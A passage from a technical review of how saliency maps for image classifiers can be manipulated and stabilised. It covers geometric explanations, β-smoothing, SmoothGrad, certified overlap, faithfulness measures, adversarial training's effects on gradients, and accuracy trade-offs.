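Each method was tested in 100 attempts with randomly chosen pairs of images. In one example, a photograph of a dog was given the map of a cat, and in another, the map displayed a message saying that the explanation had been manipulated. By three measures of similarity, the new maps closely resembled their targets and the perturbed images closely resembled the originals. The network gave every perturbed image the same label as the original, and the median change in the vector of probabilities was about 0.001.

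The attack also worked on ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, and Dombrowski and colleagues again kept the logits nearly constant. They report these results only for gradient maps, and their CIFAR-10 test used only LRP, so they tested many methods on only one network.

The network's outputs stayed stable, so a different prediction cannot explain why the map changed. The attacker could also choose nearly all of the map's content, not just disrupt it.

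### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the result geometrically. All the images with the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface were flat, the gradient would point the same way everywhere on it. The gradient can turn over a short distance only if the surface bends sharply.

For the maximum of two pixels, the "surface" is a line with a right-angled corner where the pixels are equal. The gradient turns by 90 degrees there, however short the step across the corner. Softplus with β = 10 rounds the corner to a radius of about 0.14 at its tightest point, and the gradient turns by only 5.7 degrees between (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00).

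For a softplus network in general, let *n*(*p*) be the gradient at image *p*, scaled to length 1. The theorem states that for two nearby images *p* and *q* with the same output,

$$\lVert n(p) - n(q) \rVert \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p,q) \;\le\; \beta\, C\, d(p,q)$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest curvature of the surface near the images, and *d* is the length of the shortest path between them along the surface. The proof first shows that the Hessian can't exceed β times a constant that depends on the weights. It then divides by the length of the gradient to bound the curvature, and adds up the turning along the path.

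The distance along a bent surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images, so even a small curvature limit allows nearly identical images to have different maps. *C* is also likely to be huge for a deep network because it contains products of the layers' weight norms. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining why β matters than as a guarantee for VGG-16. It covers only plain gradients, and it gives no limit for a ReLU network, where β is infinite.

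### β-smoothing and SmoothGrad

The bound suggests a simple defence, β-smoothing. The original network still makes the prediction, but the map comes from a copy that has the same weights and uses softplus instead of ReLU. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of around 1 worked well. For all six methods, lowering β moved the maps of manipulated images away from the attacker's target and back towards the original maps.

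An attacker who knows about the smoothing can attack the smoothed map directly. Dombrowski and colleagues tried this with β = 0.8. The resulting maps resembled their targets less than before, although the perturbations were about as visible or slightly more so. They show this in plots of individual attacks and report no average effect.

The comparison may overstate how much β-smoothing protects saliency maps from attack. Most of the attacks on smoothed maps ran for at most 500 steps, while most of those on ordinary maps ran for 1,500. Attacks on smoother functions may need fewer steps, but running them for longer would have been a more convincing test.

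SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017, smooths the map by averaging the gradient over noisy copies of the image:

$$\bar g(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\,\sigma^2 I)}\big[\nabla f(x+\epsilon)\big]$$

For the maximum, the first component of this average is the probability that the first pixel is still larger after noise is added. With σ = 0.1, this probability falls from 0.528 at (1.00, 0.99) to 0.472 at (1.00, 1.01), almost the same values as softplus gives with β = 10.

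SmoothGrad and β-smoothing are similar because a softplus is exactly a ReLU averaged over noise from a particular bell-shaped distribution, which looks much like a Gaussian. Dombrowski and colleagues used this to prove that the two methods agree for a network with a single ReLU layer if SmoothGrad uses that noise. The proof doesn't carry over to deeper networks, because SmoothGrad adds noise only to the pixels, while β-smoothing softens every unit separately. The researchers still observed that the two methods gave similar-looking maps and were about equally hard to attack.

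β-smoothing is cheaper because it needs one forward and one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad needs one of each for every noisy copy, typically 10 to 50 in total. A finite number of copies also adds randomness. With 50 copies, the estimate of 0.528 in the example has a standard error of about 0.07, which is more than the difference between the two points.

### Certified overlap

A defence that survives one attack may fail against a better one. In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) therefore looked for a guaranteed minimum on how many of a saliency map's top *K* pixel values stay in the top *K* under any perturbation within an ℓ2 budget ρ.

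Their method requires a map whose scores lie between 0 and 1, averaged over Gaussian noise of size σ. Such an average can't change quickly as the image moves, because nearby images share most of their noisy copies. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, a pixel value that now scores *a* is certain to stay at or above one that scores *b* if

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(a) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\Big) \ge b$$

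For example, if ρ is a tenth of σ, a pixel value scoring 0.60 stays above any that now scores below about 0.52.

At least *i* of the map's top *K* values are guaranteed to stay in the top *K* if the value at rank *i* is certain to stay above the one at rank 2*K* − *i*. If fewer than *i* stayed, at least one of the top *i* would have dropped out, and a value originally below rank 2*K* − *i* would have entered.

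For ordinary SmoothGrad, this check certifies almost nothing, partly because of sampling error. With 50 noisy copies of a 224 by 224 colour image, the error in each score is 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the procedure can only separate scores that differ by at least 0.79. Using 8,192 copies reduces the error to 0.031, but Levine and colleagues still got unsatisfactory guarantees.

Sparsified SmoothGrad gets useful robustness guarantees by changing the saliency map. It sets the largest gradient entries in each noisy copy to 1 and the rest to 0, then averages the copies. Each pixel value's score is the share of copies in which it was among the most important, so scores spread out more. The maps still looked good, but they no longer show how much more important one pixel is than another within a single copy.

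The guarantees on ImageNet cover only tiny perturbations. Levine and colleagues plot them for ρ = 0.03, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Within that limit, an attacker could change only 58 of the 150,528 values by one brightness level each. A perturbation of 8 levels everywhere, like those of Ghorbani and colleagues, is about 400 times as large.

For larger perturbations, the evidence is only experimental. On CIFAR-10, a slightly relaxed version of the sparsified map withstood attacks much better than SmoothGrad and about as well as averaging squared gradients. The attacker used a separately trained softplus network, so these results may overstate the protection against an attacker who can use the actual network.

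### Whether the smoothed map is faithful

Ghorbani and colleagues objected that the unstable map was not wrong. In the maximum example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each the correct gradient at their own point, while the smoothed gradient (0.525, 0.475) is correct at neither. A smoothed map is the exact gradient of another function, often called a surrogate.

In their work on the trade-off between complexity and faithfulness, Mehrpanah and colleagues measure the difference between the network *f* and the surrogate $\tilde f$ with an "explanation gap":

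$$\mathcal{G} = \int \lVert \nabla f(x) - \nabla \tilde f(x) \rVert_2^2 \, dx$$

For the maximum with β = 10, the quantity inside the integral is 0.45 at (1.00, 0.99) but only 0.03 at (1.00, 0.80), where the first pixel is clearly larger. The smoothed map differs most from the true gradient where the true gradient is unstable. Mehrpanah and colleagues also point out that the surrogate is usually implicit, so nobody knows how well it would classify images. Dombrowski and colleagues noticed that β-smoothing with a small β made the gradient maps of VGG-16 resemble the maps from LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution.

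This objection assumes that a faithful explanation must match the derivative. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, instead ask how well a map Φ predicts the effect of changes *I* of a size that the user cares about:

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top \Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose that in the maximum example, at (1.00, 0.99), the second pixel goes up or down by 0.05 with equal probability. Going up raises the output by 0.04, and going down leaves it unchanged. The plain gradient predicts no effect either way, so its infidelity is 0.0008. The smoothed gradient predicts a rise or fall of 0.024, which is wrong both times, but its infidelity is only 0.0004. For changes of 0.005, only the plain gradient is exactly right.

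Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that the map with the least infidelity approaches the plain gradient as the changes to the image become infinitesimal. For larger changes, it is a weighted average of Integrated Gradients. They also report that moderate smoothing made explanations both more stable and more faithful in most of their experiments. Stability can't be the only goal, because the most stable map would be the same for every image.

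I find this the most convincing answer to the objection, but it justifies smoothing only at the scale of the changes in question. Mehrpanah and colleagues show in their spectral analysis of explanation methods that the choice of scale can reverse a map. Averaging over noise suppresses the fast oscillations that differentiation amplifies, so each noise scale σ emphasizes a different band of frequencies.

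A function of two pixels, sin(*a*) + 0.05 sin(100*b*), shows the effect at *a* = *b* = 0:

| Noise σ | Importance of *a* | Importance of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 3.03 |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A change of 0.01 in pixel *b* adds 0.042 to the output, compared with 0.01 for the same change in pixel *a*. Over the full range from 0 to 1, pixel *a* can add 0.84 and pixel *b* at most 0.05. Someone studying adversarial perturbations would want the effect of the small change, while the full-range effect would be more useful to someone asking what happens if an object disappears.

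Mehrpanah and colleagues prove their version of this contradiction for squared gradients, using a formula in which fast oscillations also fade as σ grows. That formula doesn't seem to hold in general, because squared gradients are never negative and so can't cancel when averaged. In the example, the average squared gradient at σ = 0.02 is still 12.5 for pixel *b*, against 1 for pixel *a*. Even so, their pictures for ResNet-50 change considerably with the settings. They propose choosing σ by how well its frequency band matches the classifier's spectrum, or combining maps from several scales. A standard choice would make maps easier to compare, but it might not suit the user's question.

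There is also some evidence that stabilizing a map need not worsen its scores much on the usual tests. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) evaluated a stabilizing procedure, MeTFA, on RISE and ScoreCAM, neither of which uses gradients. Insertion scores fell slightly and deletion scores rose slightly, both for the worse, but the combined score stayed about the same. MeTFA did much better on "robust" versions of these scores, which the same paper proposed.

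### Smoothing the network itself

The trade-off might disappear if the network were smooth to begin with. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that a model's robustness determines that of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations "for free". For other models, they prove that composing the model with a kernel, which is in effect what SmoothGrad does, makes the explanations strictly more robust, but they argue that the resulting explanations may be less faithful.

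The first claim depends on what "robust" means, because a stable explanation requires a stable gradient, which a stable output doesn't guarantee. The maximum of two pixels is robust in the usual sense, since its output never changes by more than the largest change to a pixel, yet its saliency map can flip from one pixel to the other. Levine and colleagues found something similar when they attacked the saliency maps of networks trained on handwritten digits. A network adversarially trained to protect its predictions kept 58.5% of the top pixels in its map, compared with 57.3% for an ordinary network.

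Training with softplus targets the gradient more directly. Mehrpanah and colleagues trained small convolutional networks with ReLU or with softplus at β = 0.9 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They stopped training at a fixed validation accuracy to keep the comparison fair. For each saliency map, they computed the expected frequency, which is the power-weighted average of the map's spatial frequencies. They estimated a method's explanation gap as the difference between the expected frequency of its maps and that of the plain gradient.

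| Method | ReLU network: frequency / gap | Softplus network: frequency / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.390 / 0 | 0.202 / 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 / 0.104 | 0.196 / 0.005 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.300 / 0.090 | 0.202 / 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 / 0.097 | 0.177 / 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 / 0.007 | 0.205 / 0.003 |

The softplus network's plain gradient was smoother than any of the ReLU network's processed maps, and it had no gap because it was the gradient of the network in use. SmoothGrad made less difference for networks pretrained on ImageNet, lowering the frequency from 0.263 to 0.247 on ResNet50 and from 0.222 to 0.221 on a vision transformer.

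The gap for plain gradients is zero by definition, but the other gaps are rough estimates because the expected frequency doesn't depend on where things are in the map. The maps (1, 0) and (0, 1) contain the same amount of each frequency, so the gap between them is zero. A small gap for Integrated Gradients therefore doesn't prove that its map agrees with the gradient, although a large gap does show that a method has changed the map.

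Softplus training also can't help someone who has to explain an existing ReLU network, because the retrained network may rely on different patterns. A smoother-looking map isn't necessarily harder to attack. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how much fine detail the maps contained, not how much a perturbation could change them.

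## What adversarial training does to gradients and visualizations

Softplus training smooths a network by replacing its non-linearity, whereas adversarial training keeps the ReLU and changes the training images. Adversarial training is meant for security, and its objective doesn't reward readable gradients. But people find the gradients and feature visualizations of robust models much easier to read, even without any of the regularizers or filters described so far.

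### Gradients that follow edges

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones such as "dog" and "bird". For the photographs, they only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients for display. The adversarially trained networks' gradients followed edges and other visible parts of the object, while the ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise. Tsipras and colleagues describe these experiments as exploratory.

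They also made adversarial examples with perturbation budgets much larger than those used in training. Examples made for an ordinary network looked like the original photograph with noise added, while those made for a robust network took on features of another class and could often pass for pictures of it. Following a robust model's gradient far enough therefore changes what a person sees in the image. This also makes it less likely that the training had merely made the gradient useless to attackers, which had made some earlier defences seem effective.

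### Feature visualization by plain gradient steps

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, 2019) adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on Restricted ImageNet and on the full ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image, this budget allows each pixel's red, green and blue values to change by about two brightness levels. They used seven gradient steps to search for the worst perturbation of each training image. They then studied the network's representation *R*(*x*), the activations of the second-to-last layer.

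To visualize a unit in this layer, they started from noise or a random photograph and took 200 plain gradient steps of length 1. The nominal limit on distance from the starting image was 1,000, which 200 such steps can't reach, so the search was effectively unconstrained.

Visualizations of units in ordinary networks usually resembled the starting image or showed abstract patterns. In the robust network, they showed recognizable features, and each unit produced the same feature from different starting images. The test photographs that activated a unit most also contained its feature.

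Engstrom and colleagues also compared these pictures with visualizations of an ordinary VGG16, regularized with random shifts and rotations. Judging by eye, they found the robust network's pictures much more recognizable, but the two networks differed in architecture as well as training. The later human study by Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel supports the general finding, since a robust network's synthetic images helped people much more than those of its ordinary counterpart.

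Another experiment tested whether an image can be recovered from its representation. Starting from a photograph $x_1$, Engstrom and colleagues looked for the change that makes the network represent it like a different photograph $x_2$:

$$\min_\delta \lVert R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2) \rVert_2$$

With an ordinary network, the final image often still looked like $x_1$, although its representation nearly matched that of $x_2$. With a robust network, the final image looked like $x_2$, though not in every detail. The robust network also produced this resemblance when the search started from noise, and for photographs of classes absent from its training data.

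When the size of the image perturbation δ was limited, a small δ could bring the ordinary network's representation close to the target. The robust network's representation could get close only when δ was much larger than the training budget. This is the paper's strongest result because it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a picture. It also goes beyond the training objective, which only requires low loss for perturbations within the budget.

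The same gradient steps can edit photographs. Engstrom and colleagues increased one unit's activation and stopped as soon as it exceeded all the others in the layer. This added stripes or red limbs to a photograph while leaving its original content recognizable.

### One classifier as an image generator

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) used the same property to generate images. They started from a random image and followed the gradient of a robust ResNet-50 towards a chosen class. Similar procedures filled in missing parts of photographs, sharpened enlarged images, turned horses into zebras and made sketches look like photographs.

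The ImageNet pictures generated with the robust classifier had an Inception Score of 259.0, versus 233.1 for BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time, and 331.9 for real photographs. This score is high when a separate classifier labels the pictures confidently. On FID, where lower is better, the robust classifier did much worse than BigGAN, scoring 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The high Inception Score may therefore partly reflect patterns that raise a classifier's confidence without making a picture more realistic.

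The starting images also contributed to the realism. Santurkar and colleagues drew them from a normal distribution fitted to photographs of the target class, so they already had the class's typical colours and rough layout. A robust gradient can add convincing detail, but this experiment doesn't show that it can also produce the colours and layout.

The procedure didn't give meaningful translations with ℓ∞-robust classifiers trained to distinguish horses from zebras, apparently because the classifiers relied on backgrounds instead of the animals. The resulting images may still be good explanations of what the classifiers relied on.

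### Why the worst case removes diffuse patterns

A linear unit shows how adversarial training can change a gradient. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker who wants to lower the unit's response moves every pixel against the sign of its weight:

$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} w^\top(x+\delta) = w^\top x - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The loss, ε‖*w*‖₁, is the same sum of tiny contributions that activation maximization exploits. Suppose a network can recognize a class with either of two detectors, one that uses a strong signal from a single pixel and one that adds up weak signals from 10,000 other pixels.

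| | Single-pixel detector | Diffuse detector |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels | 1 | 10,000 |
| Signal at each pixel | 1 | 0.02 |
| Weight of each pixel | 1 | 0.01 |
| ℓ2 norm of the weights | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1 norm of the weights | 1 | 100 |
| Response without an adversary | 1 | 2 |
| Worst response at ε = 0.03 | 0.97 | −1 |

Both detectors are useful in ordinary training, especially the diffuse one, which responds more strongly to clean images. But at ε = 0.03, giving the diffuse detector any weight lowers the worst-case score, so adversarial training drops it. The gradient then covers one pixel instead of 10,001. The diffuse detector is a simple example of a non-robust feature, since it was picking up a real signal rather than noise.

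When the perturbation budget ε is below 0.02, or about five brightness levels, the diffuse detector's worst-case response remains positive, so the detector can still contribute.

Which detector is better also depends on the attack's norm. An ℓ2 attacker with budget ε lowers a response by ε‖*w*‖₂, which is the same for both detectors. With a budget of 0.03, their worst responses are 0.97 and 1.97, so the diffuse detector remains the better one. Under an ℓ2 budget, a detector's robustness depends on its total response relative to ‖*w*‖₂, not on how many pixels it uses.

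Engstrom and colleagues trained their networks against attacks with ℓ2 budgets, so the ℓ1 penalty can't directly explain the clean visualizations. A more plausible reason is that photographs contain little energy at high frequencies. A detector of fine patterns therefore tends to respond weakly to them relative to the norm of its weights, and an ℓ2 attacker can reverse its response more easily than that of a detector of coarse shapes. This is an inference from linear units and may not hold in every layer of a deep network. Engstrom and colleagues say that the training makes a network ignore small changes that people also ignore, which encourages it to use features similar to ours. This describes the result well but doesn't explain which features survive.

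### Why a tiny budget can be enough

*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, October 2026) extended the ℓ1 argument to non-linear networks. Its theory also addresses why adversarial training with a tiny budget leads to such different saliency maps when it is almost the same as ordinary training.

The reason is that many classifiers can be equally accurate, and even a tiny penalty is enough to determine which one training produces. Suppose that in every training image, the second of two pixels is exactly half as bright as the first. Then all the sets of weights in the table give the same output on any given training image, for example 1 on the image (1, 0.5).

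| Weights | ℓ1 norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 1.2 | 0.89 |
| (3, −4) | 7 | 5 |

With a budget of zero, the training objective is the same for all of these weights, so the result depends on the optimizer and the starting weights. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.001, the worst-case outputs are 0.999, 0.998, 0.9988 and 0.993, so (1, 0) is best. A smaller nonzero budget shrinks the differences but doesn't change the order. With an ℓ2 budget, the best weights would instead be (0.8, 0.4), which use both pixels.

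The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks that distinguish two classes. It lets the numbers of training images and neurons grow while ε and the penalty on large weights shrink at the same rate. A subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier that has the lowest possible expected loss and, among all such classifiers, the smallest value of

$$\int \lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_1 \, \mu(x)\,dx + \alpha\,[f]_{\mathcal B}$$

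Here μ is the density of the images, $[f]_{\mathcal B}$ measures how large the network's weights have to be, and α is the limiting ratio of the weight penalty to ε. The first term is the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient, and an ℓ1 penalty tends to push small entries to zero.

The theorem doesn't guarantee a useful saliency map for each image. Lunk and colleagues acknowledge that, because the penalty is an average, a classifier can also reduce it by having zero gradient on images far from the decision boundary. They also analyse a close variant of adversarial training that matches the usual form only for certain loss functions, and their proof doesn't cover deep networks.

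They tested the prediction on deeper networks, a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Adversarial training made the gradients sparser even with small ℓ∞ budgets, which left accuracy about the same as ordinary training. Larger budgets made the gradients sparser still, but the theorem doesn't cover this trend because it concerns budgets shrinking to zero.

Part of the evidence is the share of gradient entries below a fixed threshold. This share rises whenever all the entries shrink, even if the map keeps its shape. A better measure is Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale:

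$$\frac{\sqrt d - \lVert g \rVert_1 / \lVert g \rVert_2}{\sqrt d - 1}$$

The sparsity measure is 1 if only one entry of the gradient is nonzero and 0 if all entries are equal in magnitude. In a two-layer network that distinguished frogs from ships, it rose from about 0.12 with ordinary training to 0.20 with adversarial training and 0.22 with the variant that the theorem covers. It also rose with the ℓ∞ budget in both ResNets. Very few entries were exactly zero, so these maps are sparse only in that most values are tiny.

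The most convincing experiment changed the adversary's norm to ℓ2. Training the CIFAR-10 network this way lowered the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient but didn't increase its Hoyer sparsity, which fell slightly at larger budgets. Changing the weight penalty also had little effect. Both results fit the theory and show that a network can become more robust without its gradients becoming sparser.

### Gradients that resemble the image, or a natural change to it

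Sparsity alone doesn't make a map readable, since a few randomly placed dots are sparse too. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, explain the readability by alignment, a measure of how closely the gradient resembles the image. They define the robustness ρ(*x*) as the ℓ2 distance from the image to the nearest one with a different label, and the alignment as

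$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|x^\top \nabla f(x)|}{\lVert \nabla f(x) \rVert_2}$$

For a linear classifier with two classes and no constant term, α and ρ are equal. The distance to the boundary is the image's length times the cosine of its angle to the gradient, so the classifier is most robust at a given image when the gradient points in the same direction as the image. In the two-pixel example, the weights (0.8, 0.4) are proportional to the image (1, 0.5) and have an alignment of 1.12, compared with 1 for the sparser weights (1, 0) and 0.2 for (3, −4).

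In a ReLU network, the constants added in each layer break this equality. Etmann and colleagues prove only that an approximate measure of robustness can't exceed the alignment plus error terms, which may be large. They tested the relationship on networks made more robust by penalizing the squared size of the loss gradient during training. Median alignment rose with median robustness on ImageNet, but on digits it rose at first and then levelled off. The training used no adversarial examples, so the results suggest that readable gradients come from robustness in general rather than from adversarial training specifically.

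A map can have high alignment and still be hard to interpret. If black is encoded as zero, the black parts of a digit image add nothing to the product of image and gradient, even where the absence of a stroke matters. Shifting the pixel values also changes the alignment, as it does gradient × input.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on off-manifold robustness. The manifold is the set of natural-looking images, a tiny part of all possible pixel grids. Off-manifold changes, such as adding static, lead away from this set, while on-manifold changes, such as giving a horse stripes, lead to another natural image. If a network's output barely responds to off-manifold changes, its gradient must lie mostly along the manifold and should look like a natural change to the picture. *MAGIC* (2022) cites a similar conjecture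 that adversarial training keeps gradients closer to the image manifold.

In the two-pixel example, the manifold is the line on which the second pixel is half as bright as the first. (0.8, 0.4) fits both the alignment and off-manifold accounts, while (1, 0) fits the ℓ1 account. The first two accounts differ when the most natural change to an image doesn't resemble the image.

| | ℓ1 penalty | Alignment | Off-manifold robustness |
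|---|---|---|---|
| A robust gradient should | Use few pixels | Resemble the photograph | Resemble a natural change to the photograph |
| Effect of an ℓ2 budget | No extra sparsity | More alignment | A more natural gradient, if the budget suppresses unnatural changes |
| "Zebra" gradient on a photograph of a horse | No particular shape | No clear prediction, since the account concerns the predicted class | Stripes |

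The experiments with ℓ2 adversaries favour the ℓ1 explanation of sparsity, because robustness alone didn't make the gradients sparser. The large-budget adversarial examples fit the off-manifold account best, because the images gained features of a class that wasn't there before, which alignment with the original photograph doesn't predict.

Lunk and colleagues also show gradients for classes that aren't in the image. On a photograph of a hummingbird, an adversarially trained network gave sparse, structured maps for "goldfish" and "tennis ball" as well, while the ordinary network gave noise. This is only one photograph, but it shows that a clean map for a class needn't mean the network has found that class in the image.

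### Stability and feature-map smoothing

Adversarial training stabilizes a network's predictions, but its saliency maps can remain fragile. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi tested whether smoothing activations inside the network makes the maps less fragile. After the first convolutional or residual block, they inserted a block that blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter, mixes the blurred channels and adds the result to the original activations. They trained the network with this block in place, so the gradient comes from the same network that makes the predictions.

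They compared ordinary training, adversarial training alone, and adversarial training with the smoothing block on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale images of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. The table gives the results for plain gradients on 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly.

| Measure | Dataset | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
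| Sparsity (higher means sparser) | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Imagenette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | Fashion-MNIST | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| | Imagenette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |
| Faithfulness score (higher is better) | Fashion-MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| | CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
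| | Imagenette | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Sparsity here is the Gini index, which measures how unequally importance is distributed over the pixels. Sparsity barely rose on Imagenette, where training perturbations were limited to one brightness level, compared with about 25 levels on the other datasets.

The instability score compares changes in the map with changes in the network's outputs. Bhusal and colleagues conclude from it that adversarial training can leave explanations brittle, because the maps may change even when the logits hardly change. The Gaussian block improved the score, but only slightly on CIFAR-10, and never brought it down to the ordinary network's level. Median filters brought it down to that level on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette.

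This score can mislead when the networks differ in robustness. Suppose that noise changes an ordinary network's map by 40% and its logits by 4, and a robust network's map by 20% and its logits by 1. Dividing the map's change by the logits' change gives 10 for the ordinary network and 20 for the robust one, so the robust network seems less stable although its map changed half as much. When Bhusal and colleagues directly compared maps from before and after adding Gaussian noise, the maps were more similar for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones, and smoothing increased the similarity further. Adversarial training seems to have made the maps more stable under noise, but it improved the stability of the outputs more. Neither the score nor the direct comparison tests a deliberate attack on the map.

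The faithfulness score measures how much the network's accuracy falls when the pixels marked as most important are removed. Smoothing raised the score for plain gradients but lowered it for Integrated Gradients, from 0.31 to 0.28 on Fashion-MNIST and from 0.40 to 0.38 on Imagenette. Comparing scores across networks is also risky, because if one network is generally more sensitive to missing pixels, its maps can score higher without being better.

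Bhusal and colleagues also showed maps for 20 images to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision, without telling them which network each map came from. The students rated each map from 1 to 5 on whether it was sufficient to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
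| Trust | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| Chosen as easiest to understand | 15% | 27% | 58% |

Students often described the maps from adversarial training alone as sharper but missing parts of the object's structure, as one would expect from a sparse gradient. The study is good evidence that people prefer the smoothed maps, but it measures how plausible the maps look, since nobody had to predict what a network would do.

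### The costs

The readable gradients come from a less accurate classifier. All the robust networks in the table were adversarially trained with the attack budgets shown.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary accuracy | Robust model's accuracy | Robust model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 98.0% | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 3 | 76.1% | 57.9% | 35.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 89.9% | 79.9% | 67.7% |
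| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 54.3% |
| Imagenette | ℓ∞, 1/255 | 96.3% | 70.8% | 12.2% |

The ImageNet figures are from Engstrom and colleagues, and the last three rows from Bhusal and colleagues (2026). Adding the smoothing block to the Imagenette network lowered its clean accuracy further, to 66.6%. The robust ImageNet model that Santurkar and colleagues used for synthesis was only 45% accurate, so convincing pictures don't require a good classifier.

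The amount of accuracy lost depends heavily on the details of training. The Imagenette network lost 25.5 percentage points with a budget of one brightness level, whereas Lunk and colleagues report that small budgets reduce accuracy only slightly on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The large Imagenette loss probably has more to do with that particular training run than with robustness.

Researchers disagree about whether some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues prove that it is unavoidable in an artificial task with one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak ones. With 10,000 weak features, each shifted by 0.03 towards the correct class and with a standard deviation of 1, their average gives the right answer 99.9% of the time. An attacker who shifts each weak feature by 0.06 towards the wrong class makes the average wrong 99.9% of the time. In this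 task, any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on clean data is right at most 19% of the time under attack, while one that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) objects that this attacker doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. This is a good objection because, after the attack, the weak features look exactly as they would for the other class and usually outweigh the strong one, so even an observer who knew the whole distribution would change their answer. By contrast, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a dog doesn't make it more likely to show a cat.

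*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) also concludes that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification, because very similar images from different classes rarely occur in standard test sets. In principle, a classifier could therefore be both accurate and robust. But current training methods don't necessarily find one, so anyone who trains a network for its gradients has to accept the accuracy those methods achieve. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly for digits, but the advantage disappeared with more data.

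Searching for perturbations also makes training take much more computation. Each attack step adds a forward and a backward pass to the usual pair that updates the weights. Engstrom and colleagues used seven steps, so their training took roughly eight times as much computation as standard training on the same number of images. Bhusal and colleagues used 20 steps for Imagenette and 40 for the smaller images, which takes about 21 and 41 times as much.

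A smaller budget reduces the loss of accuracy but not the number of attack steps. Lunk and colleagues' results suggest that a small ℓ∞ budget may be enough for sparse saliency maps. It is less clear how small the budget can be for feature visualization by plain gradient steps. *MAGIC* generates images with a "quasi-robust" classifier, whose small budget lets it keep a high accuracy, but it also uses a generative adversarial network to restrict the possible images, so the results don't depend on the classifier's gradients alone.

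## Whether the removed patterns are artifacts or features the network uses

Adversarial training removes fine patterns from the gradient and also lowers accuracy, which weakly suggests that the patterns were useful to the network. They may be by-products of pooling, striding and differentiation, in which case removing them improves an explanation. But they may instead come from details of photographs that the network relies on and people overlook, and an explanation without them would then leave out part of the decision. One gradient can contain both kinds of pattern, so the questions are how much of each it contains and whether anyone can tell them apart.

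### Training a network on images that look mislabelled

The best-known evidence that the patterns carry information comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if its average product with the label is positive. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive under the worst perturbation in the budget:

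$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

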